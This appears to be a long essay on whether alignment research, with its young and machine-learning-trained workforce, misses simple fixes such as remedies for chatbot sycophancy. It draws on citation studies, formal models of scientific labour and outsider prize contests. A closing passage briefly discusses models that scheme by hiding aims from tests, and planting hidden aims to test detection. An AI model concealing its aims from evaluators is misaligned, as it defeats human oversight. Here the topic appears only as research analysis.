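Sixty percent of safety papers cite nothing from the ethics field, and 75% of ethics papers cite nothing from safety. So a substantial minority of safety researchers at least know that the ethics literature exists. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to design or judge it, are almost entirely absent from safety papers.

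A field that lacks contact with others can also accept a bad fix. One paper in their collection reports that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models' predictions against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would have missed this bias and judged the methods successful.

### The disciplines behind the papers

None of these studies counts how many alignment authors trained in psychology, economics or control theory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list as an open question how each field's mix of disciplines affects its problems and methods.

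Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that AI research as a whole has come to rely more on other disciplines. An alignment researcher with a machine learning background therefore doesn't come from a field that is closed to outside ideas. But the study does not separate out alignment papers, which could rely on other disciplines more or less than the average AI paper.

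For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and noted which academic subjects the papers mentioned. One of the six themes they found was how humans and machines learn and reason about values, which is partly a matter of psychology.

The selection method could bias the result in either direction. The database search accepted only papers tagged as computer science, so it would have missed an article tagged only as economics. But a paper also had to define value alignment and discuss its difficulties. This favours conceptual papers, which are more likely than short experimental ones to draw on philosophy or psychology. The search also stopped at November 2023, before most of the recent growth.

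The evidence on control theory is mainly opinion. *Out of Control* (2025), a position paper, argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models and lacks the formal methods common in the control literature. That may well be true, but the argument is about what researchers should do, and it comes from people who want more control theory.

### What a count of papers misses

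Many alignment researchers publish on forums, in workshops or as preprints, and the conference counts leave most of that out. AI companies also do a lot of work that they never publish. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tries to measure the companies' priorities by counting their papers, but opens with a warning that the link between the two is dubious. Paper counts are especially likely to miss simple fixes, because company engineers can test them in days without writing anything up.

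The conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and reviewers tend to want a new method or a large improvement. A paper reporting that three lines of instructions slightly reduce a fault might not get in, and one reporting no effect would be even less likely to. Researchers who expect rejection may not write the paper.

Publication is also a weak guide to whether a fix works. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny, one person did the coding, and a new paper can seldom cite later replications of its own result. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a single published test as settling whether a fix works.

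Topic labels also do not measure the variety of ideas within a topic. The 457 papers on alignment training would have the same label whether they contained hundreds of distinct ideas or hundreds of small changes to one idea. A field that spread its papers evenly over all 17 topics but used one standard method in each could therefore try fewer ideas than a field that worked on a single topic in many different ways.

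Suppose someone had tested the sealed answer, in which a chatbot commits to a reply before it sees the user's opinion. A paper on the test might be classified under alignment training, safeguards or truthfulness, and it would barely change the totals for those topics. If nobody had written up the test, there would be no title or abstract to classify.

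## What formal models say about a group's makeup and the ideas it tries

A count of papers leaves out ideas that nobody tried, but probability theory can show how easily a field of a given size might miss an idea. Philosophers and social scientists have also built more elaborate models in which simulated scientists search for solutions together.

### The chance that nobody tries an idea

Suppose that *n* people work in a field and that each has the same small probability *p* of trying a certain idea, regardless of what the others do. Each person fails to try it with probability 1 − *p*, so

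chance that nobody tries the idea = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As an invented example, suppose that 600 people, close to the field's estimated technical staff in 2025, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying an idea. The chance that nobody tries it is 55%. Doubling the field to 1,200 similar people lowers this to 30%. If instead six of the original 600 come from a discipline where the idea is familiar, and each of them has a 1 in 5 chance of trying it, the chance that nobody does falls to 14%. For this idea, one such outsider reduces the chance that it goes untried as much as about 223 of the original staff do.

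The comparison depends heavily on the invented 1 in 5 figure. If the outsiders' chance were below about 1 in 10, doubling the field would work better. The example also treats the six outsiders as independent. If they are all psychologists who try the idea only if psychology courses teach it, either all six try it or none do. The chance of missing it then rises from 14% to 44%, and hiring from six different disciplines would have worked better.

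Variety helps little in finding an idea specified in advance. If all 600 people had the mixed group's average chance of finding the idea, about 0.3%, they would miss it 17% of the time, not much worse than the mixed group's 14%. Variety is useful because nobody knows beforehand which idea is missing. Psychologists might be very likely to find one missing idea but very unlikely to find the next, which an economist would see at once.

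So far the original staff have all missed the idea separately. Now let *q* be the probability that the idea lies in a shared blind spot, where nobody with the usual training would try it. Then

chance that nobody tries the idea = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This cannot fall below *q*, however many similar people join. The table uses an invented *q* of 40% and assumes the six outsiders do not share the blind spot.

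| Group | No shared blind spot | 40% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 600 similar people | 55% | 73% |
| 1,200 similar people | 30% | 58% |
| 10,000 similar people | Under 0.01% | 40% |
| 594 similar people and 6 outsiders | 14% | 19% |

The same figures affect how much an outsider can conclude from hearing nothing about a fix. Suppose that a working fix is as likely to exist as not, and that the outsider would have heard of it if anyone had tried it. If the field would miss such a fix 55% of the time, there is still a 35% chance that one exists when the outsider has heard nothing, compared with 13% if the field would miss it 14% of the time.

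The example shows that a field of 600 people could easily miss an idea without anyone being careless. Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for alignment research, so the example is not evidence that the field is missing anything.

### Spreading people over known approaches

A field can also neglect an idea that everyone knows about. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked when a scientific community would do better if some members worked on an approach that they all consider inferior. His example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks the community was better off for it.

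In his main model, *N* scientists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use one of two methods, and at most one of the methods will work. If *n* people use method 1, it succeeds with probability

*p*₁(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p*₁ is the chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Method 2 has the same formula with a lower limit, *p*₂. The first few people on a method add the most, so after a certain point the next person is more useful on the worse method. The best number to put on method 1 is

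*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

With invented values of *N* = 100, *k* = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, this puts 53 people on the better method and 47 on the worse one. The group's chance of success is then 89%, compared with 60% if all 100 sensibly choose the better method.

Kitcher then replaced these high-minded scientists with selfish ones who want a prize. Everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of getting it, so a crowded method becomes less attractive. In the example, the selfish scientists settle at 68 on the better method and 32 on the worse, and their chance of success is less than one percentage point below the best possible. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) makes a related argument about real science, where the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. He treats this custom as a way to allocate effort among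 research programmes for society's benefit.

In Kitcher's model, both methods lead to the same prize, so people who want credit have a reason to try the neglected one. In the example, the first person to leave a crowd of 100 for the untried method has almost five times as good a chance of winning as those who stay. That person would stay if success with the untried method earned less than about a fifth as much credit as success with the other. In alignment research, a three-line instruction that slightly reduces flattery probably earns much less credit than a new training method, so people who want credit could avoid working on it.

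Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. A large community can get stuck on a popular method because no one gains by switching alone. He proposed that a laboratory head could solve this by moving a whole group of students at once. Mentors who choose projects for alignment fellows have some of this power. Using it would help with an ambitious neglected agenda, but a fix that one person can test in two weeks doesn't need a group.

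Critics have questioned how well credit guides real scientists. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens's case relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from checking findings. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that the argument overlooks how news of discoveries spreads through a community. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that the division of labor also depends on institutions inside and outside science.

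A more basic limitation of Kitcher's model, for the question of missed fixes, is that its scientists already know all the methods. The model therefore applies only to fixes that people have thought of but not tested.

### Diverse teams against the best individuals

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled how people with different methods search for a solution together. The simulation puts 2,000 points around a circle and gives each a random value. Each problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. A solver with the list (12, 4, 13) looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the cycle until three looks in a row find nothing better. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when nobody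 can improve on the current point.

Hong and Page's model has 6,840 possible problem solvers. They compared a team of the ten who did best alone with a team of ten chosen at random, and the random team did better. Their explanation was that the best solvers tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and got the same result. The lists she printed help explain it. Her top ten included (10, 6, 17), (17, 10, 6) and (6, 10, 17), which are the same three steps in different orders. Together, the ten best solvers used only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while one random team used 19 and the average random team would use about 16. A team gets stuck only when none of its steps leads anywhere better, so a team with more kinds of step gets stuck less often.

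This differs from the missed-idea calculation, in which one person finds the whole idea alone. In *Making the Difference*, Page emphasises that the benefits in problem solving come from combining people's tools rather than from holding a varied portfolio of them. One person can continue from where another got stuck. For example, an alignment researcher might find that removing the user's opinion from a question reduces flattery but loses useful information, and a colleague with different training might know how to restore it.

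Thompson nevertheless thought that the paper misused mathematics. Hong and Page had also published a theorem, which Page later presented in a book as proof that diversity beats ability. The theorem assumes that any one solver sometimes gets stuck, that all the different solvers together never do, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Solvers are then drawn at random, with repetition, from a fixed pool.

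Thompson illustrates the theorem with a pool of six kinds of solver. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the best answer. The fifty best of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, which sometimes fails. The random fifty therefore do better, but only because the assumptions guarantee it. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as stated and needed the further condition that no two points have the same value.

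She was right that this tells an employer very little, since employers don't choose among thousands of exact copies of six people. Exact copies are an extreme case of a shared blind spot, and people with the same degree are much less alike.

Thompson's objection to the simulation is less decisive. She built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than the median random team, so she credited the original result to randomness. But that measure compares solvers' lists of step lengths position by position, so it rates (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. A team can get the top score with only ten step lengths, the same number as her ten best solvers had between them. Her result shows that the measure is poor, but it doesn't settle whether having more step lengths is what helps.

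A more serious problem is that every point on the circle has a random value, so knowing one part of the circle is no help in another, and there is little for an expert to be expert in. When other researchers gave nearby points similar values, the team of the best solvers won, although a larger pool of search methods again favoured diverse teams. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* likewise says that random teams tend to be more varied than expert teams if the problem is rugged enough, with many separate peaks, and many search methods are available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates two versions of the model and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

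The simulation suggests that excellent people can make a poor team if they are excellent in the same way. It doesn't support filling a field at random. Choosing fellows by one combined score for research and coding skill could produce such a team, but so could replacing them with six people from the same psychology department.

### Followers and mavericks

Hong and Page's solvers differ in how they search, but scientists may also differ in how they respond to other people's work. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a map of 10,201 squares, each an approach with its own questions, instruments and methods. Most squares are worthless, and the worthwhile ones form two hills. The scientists cannot see the whole map, which makes the model more realistic than Kitcher's, in which everyone knows each method's prospects.

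Weisberg and Muldoon compared scientists who ignored their colleagues with two other types. Followers preferred neighbouring squares that someone had already visited and found better, while mavericks preferred squares that nobody had visited. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored 17% of the worthwhile squares, while 400 mavericks explored 90% in 200 rounds. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored to 28%, which Weisberg and Muldoon thought was partly because the mavericks helped followers who were stuck. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

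Much of this result came from programming errors, which weakens it as an argument for bringing a few outsiders into alignment research. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) examined the original code and found that followers would move to a visited square if it was *as good as* their own, when they should have moved only if it was better. A follower alone in the worthless region therefore moved back and forth forever between two equally worthless squares.

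With the error corrected, mavericks no longer helped followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the worthwhile squares without mavericks and 21% alongside 50 mavericks. The mixed group still explored more in total, but all of the increase came from the mavericks' own work.

Another error had made the scientists who ignored their colleagues stay still 98% of the time in the worthless region. After Alexander and colleagues fixed it, 100 of these scientists explored 67% of the worthwhile squares in 200 rounds, compared with 37% for 100 mavericks. This contradicted the earlier claim that mavericks were far better than everyone else.

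Alexander and colleagues also tested a population in which everyone followed the same rule of turning away from anyone who came too close. These scientists could occasionally tell which way was uphill. A hundred of them typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, while a hundred mavericks took 54. A group whose members all think alike can therefore still spread out over many approaches if they pay attention to where the others are. Applied to alignment research, this means that people with similar training don't have to choose similar projects. A funder could get some of the same effect by declining to fund experiments that have already been repeated many times.

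The two smooth hills also give an advantage to people who learn from each other. Alexander and colleagues tried problems in which the value of each choice depends on many other choices, so that a change that helps one scientist may hurt another. Copying successful changes made almost no difference to the final results when the values were random, but it sped up progress when they were related. Nobody knows which kind of problem alignment research poses, and it may well differ from one fault to another.

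Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, found Weisberg and Muldoon's choices implausible and built a different map model, in which dividing the labour did help. It stopped helping if scientists were too inflexible about changing topic or knew too little about work unlike their own. The second condition is a problem for alignment research if forum readers and conference authors miss much of each other's work. Hiring a control engineer would then add less than the missed-idea calculation suggests, because fewer people would build on her findings.

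### Agreeing too early

More communication is not always better, however. The philosopher Kevin Zollman is known for models in which scientists who share results too freely settle on the wrong answer. Imagine that a fix really works but that a quick test has a 30% chance of suggesting otherwise. If one team tests it, announces the result and everyone believes it, the field wrongly drops the fix 30% of the time. If five teams test it before hearing from each other and then go with the majority, the field drops it 16% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

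*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reviews formal models of how groups solve problems. In one common type, scientists repeatedly choose between slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and they learn from their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Larger networks with fewer connections are more likely to settle on the better machine, because bad luck in one part of the network is less likely to make everyone stop trying it.

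Smaldino and colleagues argue that many other arrangements work in the same way. Groups do better if they start with more varied solutions, meet less often, copy each other imperfectly or are reluctant to change their minds, because each of these preserves different solutions for longer. Reaching a better answer this way takes more time, and the group should eventually agree, since otherwise it cannot use its best solution. In one family of models, organisations learned more accurately when their members were slower to adopt the organisation's beliefs. A newcomer to alignment research who quickly learns why everybody dismisses an idea may therefore be less useful, for a while, than one who does not yet know the reasons.

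The advantage depends on the problem being hard. Smaldino and colleagues note that the main exceptions are problems simple enough for plain trial and error, and groups whose members have conflicting incentives. In the example above, if a quick test misled people only 5% of the time, a single team would wrongly drop the fix 5% of the time, and a majority of five teams would do so about 0.1% of the time. The same four extra tests would then reduce the error rate by about 5 percentage points instead of 14.

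Simple fixes are easy to test, but the results are sometimes hard to interpret. Telling a model not to flatter has helped in some experiments and made things worse in others, so one bad result could easily have put people off. In a close-knit field, where most people hear about that result within a week, few may try again.

Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, used simulations to study how to arrange people with different knowledge and abilities in a network. It was best to mix people with different abilities locally. But keeping people with the same knowledge near each other worked better in the long run, because it preserved differences across the whole network. If that carries over to real research, an economist who stays in an economics department and works on alignment with a grant may contribute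 more than one who joins a machine learning team and gradually adopts its assumptions. Thoma's model implies that the economists and the machine learning researchers would still have to read each other's work.

### Fitting the models to alignment research

The scientists in most of these models choose their own approach, whereas alignment fellows often work on a mentor's project. In the missed-idea calculation, *p* is the chance that a person both thinks of an idea and gets to try it. If each of the six outsiders has a 1 in 5 chance of thinking of a fix, but a mentor approves only one in ten such proposals, their *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The chance that the field misses the fix then rises from 14% to 49%, nearly what it was without them. A programme that recruits from more disciplines but keeps the same approval process could therefore see almost no benefit. Letting fellows spend two weeks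 on an idea of their own would raise *p* and take little time.

How much a person's discipline affects *p* is also uncertain. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* separates two things that can vary in Hong and Page's general framework: a person's perspective, or how they represent the possible solutions, and their heuristic, or how they search through them. A psychologist might describe flattery by a chatbot as conformity and then suggest the same changes to the training data as everyone else. In that case, *p* would still be 1 in 1,000. If the description instead led her to the sealed answer, the invented fix in which a chatbot commits to a reply first, her training would have raised *p* for an idea that others were unlikely to have.

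A person's degree or age does not show which of these will happen. None of these models includes how long someone has been a researcher or worked in a field, so studies of real scientists are needed to find out whether young people or newcomers try more unusual ideas.

Finally, an idea everyone has missed may be a bad one. In Hong and Page's simulation, a solver knows immediately and without error whether a new point is better. Real tests take time and can be wrong. Suppose a more varied field produces 50 new simple fixes, two of which work, and each takes one person two weeks to test. Testing them all would take about two person-years, which is little for a field of 600 people. But if the tests wrongly approve 5% of the fixes that don't work, two or three useless fixes will pass along with the two good ones, so at least half of the apparent successes will probably be false.

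Retesting the apparent successes would remove nearly all of the false ones, but it would take another eight to ten weeks of work. If only whoever reports a fix first gets credit, few people have a reason to retest.

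## What studies of other sciences show about age and outsiders

Alignment research is too new for anyone to have followed its members through whole careers, but older sciences have decades of records. Most studies of these records measure a scientist's age by the years since their first publication. This approximates career age, but it counts an engineer who publishes her first paper after twenty years in industry as a beginner. A 25-year-old who has just finished a doctorate in the same subject may also count as a beginner but, unlike the engineer, is not an outsider to academic research. Evidence about young scientists therefore may not apply to outsiders, and vice versa.

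### Who takes up new ideas

In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya traced new ideas in biomedicine by searching the text of nearly all the field's articles since 1946 for new terms and looking at who used them early. The most successful term was "polymerase chain reaction", a method of copying DNA, which appears in more than 176,000 titles or abstracts. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas.

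According to BioEd Online, the very newest biomedical scientists did not share this lead. Many MATS fellows probably have few publications or none, so they may have more in common with those scientists than with the slightly older ones who did best.

Another limitation is that the method measures how readily people take up ideas that others may have proposed, rather than how creative they are. If a hundred alignment fellows all tried a technique in the month after it appeared, they would all count as early adopters, even though they were all exploring the same idea.

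Packalen and Bhattacharya also found that papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to try newer ideas. In biomedicine, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory. A fellow and a mentor make a similar pair, so the result is mildly encouraging for fellowship programmes. But it doesn't show which of the two had the idea. The pairs may also differ in experience, since a biomedical last author may have decades of it, while an alignment mentor may have only a few years in the field.

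### What young scientists have not read

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, examined the references cited by 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of a scholar's references rose by about one month for each year of their career, from around eight years at the start to twelve after forty years. The work a scholar cited most often over their career tended to date from just before their first paper.

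A young workforce will therefore probably search recent ideas thoroughly but remember older ones badly, and its members will have the same gaps because of when they trained rather than what they studied. In a field whose members started at different times between 1985 and 2025, favourite references would be spread over four decades. If nearly everyone started in the past five years, those references would mostly come from the same few years, and perhaps nobody would know of an idea that was tested and dropped in 1998.

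The sealed answer, the invented remedy in which a chatbot commits to a reply first, is based on a committee practice much older than chatbots. Someone who reads only recent papers on language models is unlikely to come across that practice.

Discipline seems to affect the age of the work researchers cite at least as much as their own age does. References in computer science were about 7 years old on average, the youngest of any field in the study, compared with nearly 13 in mathematics. The average age of a researcher's references rises by one month per year of career, so a forty-year career adds only a little over three years. Replacing young machine learning researchers with older ones who had read only machine learning would therefore add less knowledge of older work than these career trends might suggest.

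Cui and colleagues also found that scholars criticise more as they age and tend to criticise papers by people younger than themselves. This could help explain how a plausible objection from a senior researcher stops people from testing an idea. However, the study treated any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work as criticism, so some of what it counted may be ordinary comparison.

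### Older scientists combine, younger ones replace

In May 2026, *Science* published a larger study by the same three researchers and Yiling Lin. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study covers 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020 and distinguishes two kinds of creativity. Novelty, which means connecting ideas that nobody had connected before, rose with career age, while disruption, which means replacing established ideas with new ones, fell.

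This gives some reason to doubt that young people will find the simple fixes that others have missed. Applying a committee practice to chatbots, for example, connects two existing ideas rather than replacing one, and older scientists did more of that kind of work.

The evidence on disruption is also weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The study measured it with an index based on later citations:

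*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 supposedly means that the paper has made the work before it unnecessary.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that a paper with almost no influence can get a high score. If two later papers cite it without its references, one cites it with them and none cite only the references, then *D* = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A useful simple fix could easily score close to zero. Suppose a paper on the sealed answer cites several famous papers on sycophancy. If 20 later papers cite it without its references, 10 cite it with them and 970 cite only the famous papers, then *D* = (20 − 10)/1000 = 0.01, even if the fix works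 perfectly.

Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed the study's data by country. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers. China's scientists had about the same average career age, but only 26.9% of their papers had positive scores. The most likely explanation is that the index partly reflects local citation habits or the size of a country's research system. That makes it a poor way to compare countries. The country comparison does not disprove the decline over individual careers, because a scientist's country usually stays the same while their career age rises.

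The *Science* study also used a change in the law to look for a causal effect. American universities had to stop enforcing a retirement age in 1994, and American scientists afterwards cited somewhat older work relative to British scientists. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. Their other objection, that references had been getting older for a century anyway, is less convincing because comparing the two countries removes any trend they share. Even if the effect is real, references a few months older are very weak evidence that anyone missed a good idea.

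### The scientists who leave

People who quit can also distort comparisons by age. In The Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa suggested that disruptive researchers may leave academia early, which would make those who remain seem to have become more conservative. Early departures can't explain the whole decline, because the *Science* study also found a sharp drop in disruption among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. These scientists may still be unusual, since few people publish for that long.

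When weaker researchers leave a field, their departure can also hide a decline among those who stay. Suppose half of the beginners have good ideas in 30% of their papers and the other half in 10%, for an average of 20%. If the weaker half leaves and the stronger half's rate drops to 20%, the average is still 20%, so experience seems to make no difference even though the researchers who stayed got worse.

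Yu and colleagues (2022) think that weaker scientists tend to leave research, which can hide how ageing affects those who stay. They studied about 7 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009, according to Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations*. Gerald Marschke, one of the researchers, told SciTechDaily that older scientists are the ones who have stood the test of time, but that on average they are past their best. An employer who wants good work may therefore do equally well with older or younger scientists, but a study of how ageing affects a person has to follow the same people over time.

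### A longer climb to the frontier

Research on major discoveries gives less support to the idea that scientists do their best work when young. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites work by Wray, who found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries. In *Q&A*, Luiggi recalls that Isaac Newton was 23 when he developed his theory of gravitation and Einstein was 26 when he published the paper that won him a Nobel Prize. The article is about a study which found that the age at which scientists produce their most valuable work rose over the past century. Jones and Weinberg (2011) documented this rise among Nobel Prize winners. Prize winners are very unusual, so their ages are only a rough guide to how ordinary researchers develop.

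Benjamin Jones (2009) offers an explanation he calls the burden of knowledge. As a science accumulates results, each new generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People respond by training longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams. A specialist is less likely to notice that someone in another field has already solved the problem.

Alignment has a much smaller literature than physics, so a capable newcomer can begin useful experiments within months. Bringing in an idea from another field requires much more learning, because the researcher has to know both fields. Someone who studied the psychology of conformity for fifteen years before learning how to test a chatbot has already done most of that learning. A 23-year-old would have to start from the beginning, and a ten-week fellowship leaves little time for it.

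### Outsiders who win prizes

The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offered cash for solutions to scientific problems that their own laboratories had usually failed to solve. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 of these problems, which came from 26 firms. Solvers could not see each other's entries, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. The companies awarded prizes for 49 of the problems, or about 30%.

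Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete responses, including 39 from winners. After adjusting for who chose to enter, they found that people further from the problem's field were more likely to win.

Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. If this is a relative increase, it is small, since going from 1 to 7 would raise a 12% chance of winning to about 14%. But they may have meant 3.3 percentage points, because researchers who use this kind of model usually report changes in probability, and they describe another of their results that way. The difference between the two ends of the scale would then be about 20 points, which is large. Either way, the standard error was 1.7, so the data are compatible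 with anything from no effect to twice the reported one. When they left out people who had worked in teams, the result was no longer statistically significant.

The measure is also flawed. People rated their own distance from the problem after submitting, and the winners knew they had won. Someone who had just beaten a company's specialists might well remember being more of an outsider than they were.

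Jeppesen and Lakhani also estimate that being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4%, which they attribute to women being on the margins of the scientific establishment. Among all 993 people who submitted solutions, however, 9 of 113 women won (8.0%), compared with 50 of 880 men (5.7%). A gap that small could easily be chance, though these raw figures lack the adjustments in the main analysis.

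Some of the study's other findings are more relevant to missed fixes. About 72% of the winners based their solution at least partly on one that they or somebody else had already developed. Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their entry, or nearly three working weeks. Many winners therefore adapted an existing answer to a new problem in a fairly short time. A psychologist might arrive at the sealed answer in a similar way.

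The solvers weren't beginners, however. Sixty-five percent had a doctorate, and on average they had finished their education 16 years earlier. The contests are evidence for recruiting experienced people from other fields, but they give no particular reason to recruit people with little experience in any field. Solvers who listed fewer scientific interests also seemed slightly more likely to win, which suggests that the most useful outsiders may be specialists in another field, but this result was weak.

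The InnoCentive figures also show how rarely any one outsider succeeds. On average, 241 people read each problem and about 10 submitted a solution. Across all 166 problems, there were 75 winning entries, or about one for every 530 readings and one for every 22 submissions. In the invented example about missed ideas, six outsiders each have a 1 in 5 chance, which is far above either rate. A simple fix should be easier to find than the answer to a problem that a company laboratory failed to solve, but hiring six economists would probably still not produce a breakthrough.

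### When outsiders move in

Contest solvers go back to their own work afterwards, but Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied a more lasting kind of entry, into subfields where a star scientist has died. Cui and colleagues report that the study compared nearly 500 star life scientists who died early with similar scientists who kept working, and found more innovation in the subfields that had lost a star. Much of the new work came from people who hadn't been active in those subfields before.

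Because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a subfield, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of old and young scientists. It suggests that capable outsiders were available and that something about the star's presence had kept them away. But they were outsiders only to the subfield, and most were probably still life scientists, so the study is weak evidence of what would happen if economists moved into alignment research.

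A 2025 study in *Nature* describes a "pivot penalty": the further a piece of work lies from its author's past research, the less impact it tends to have. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of the paper praises the data but raises other possible explanations, including changes in what journals prefer and the timing of rewards. The referee also says the paper does too little to explore the benefits of pivoting.

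The pivot penalty and the contest results are compatible because the first concerns the average result and the second concerns the best one. Suppose 50 researchers move into alignment from other fields, 49 write papers nobody cites, and one finds a simple fix for sycophancy. Their average impact would be very low, but the field would still have the fix. InnoCentive's clients could ignore the failures because they paid only for solutions that worked. A researcher who changes fields and fails loses years of their career, so an individual can be wise to stay put even if the field would benefit from more people moving.

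Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found a benefit for people who keep moving. They measured how the number of fields a scientist had worked in, *F*, grew with the number of papers, *N*:

*F* ∼ *N*^β

A higher β means the person enters new fields faster. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, among other fields, had a β of 0.72, while the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had 0.23. At these rates, Simon would have entered about 28 fields after 100 papers, and Abbiendi about 3.

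The quarter of scientists with the highest β produced more disruptive papers throughout their careers than the quarter with the lowest. Their late-career papers were about as disruptive as the specialists' early ones. They also published less. The study uses the same disruption index that Larrègue and Gingras criticise. A paper that few people cite can still score high on that index, which may explain part of the apparent conflict with the pivot penalty.

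Lin and colleagues also found that papers drawing on more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive, whereas teams with more generalists did better however many fields they cited. They conclude that the advantage comes from people who keep renewing their ideas, and not just from a team having more kinds of knowledge. If they are right, five specialists from different fields may be a poor substitute for one person who has worked in several of them. They also found that scientists tend to resemble their advisors in how widely they range, so a mentor who has only worked on one kind of problem may pass that habit on.

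### Getting past the reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower marks to more novel research proposals. A low mark can be justified, because a novel proposal may be less likely to work. But if reviewers mark down novelty in itself, they will turn away some of the unusual ideas that outsiders are recruited for, and those ideas may never be tested.

The InnoCentive contests largely avoided this problem because the companies judged solutions instead of research plans. Mentors could avoid it too for simple fixes by judging a fellow's test results instead of the proposal.

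Young alignment researchers may have a funding advantage over young biomedical researchers, who wait a long time for their own grants. A MATS fellow in their twenties already has a computing budget. In the United States, the average age at which researchers with a PhD received their first major grant from the National Institutes of Health rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004.

### How far the findings carry over

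The contest results apply best to alignment failures that someone can state clearly and score. Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that firms can use outside solvers only when the firms know what would count as a solution, even if they don't know how to reach it. For each problem, InnoCentive's staff and the firm's scientists wrote a two- to three-page description that included the criteria for success and that people from other fields could follow.

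Some alignment failures fit this contest format. Organisers could ask for a way to stop a model from agreeing with wrong sums without making it reject correct criticism or get worse at other tasks. They could score every entry on questions the entrants had never seen. A psychologist could enter without knowing the field's politics or having a friend in it, as long as she heard about the contest and had some help with the programming.

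Scheming is much harder to turn into a contest, because a model that has stopped pursuing hidden aims and one that has become better at hiding them could give the same answers on a test. Organisers could plant a hidden aim in a model and ask entrants to find or remove it, but a method that worked on the planted aim might fail on one that arose on its own. For failures like these, someone who understands the problem has to judge an outsider's proposal, so reviewers' preferences again affect the outcome.

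The contests also began after a company's own specialists had failed, so someone had usually tried the obvious approaches already. They are therefore a good comparison for faults that alignment researchers have worked hard to fix without success. The comparison is weaker if nobody has looked for a simple fix because such work brings little credit, since an insider with two free weeks might then find one as easily as an outsider.

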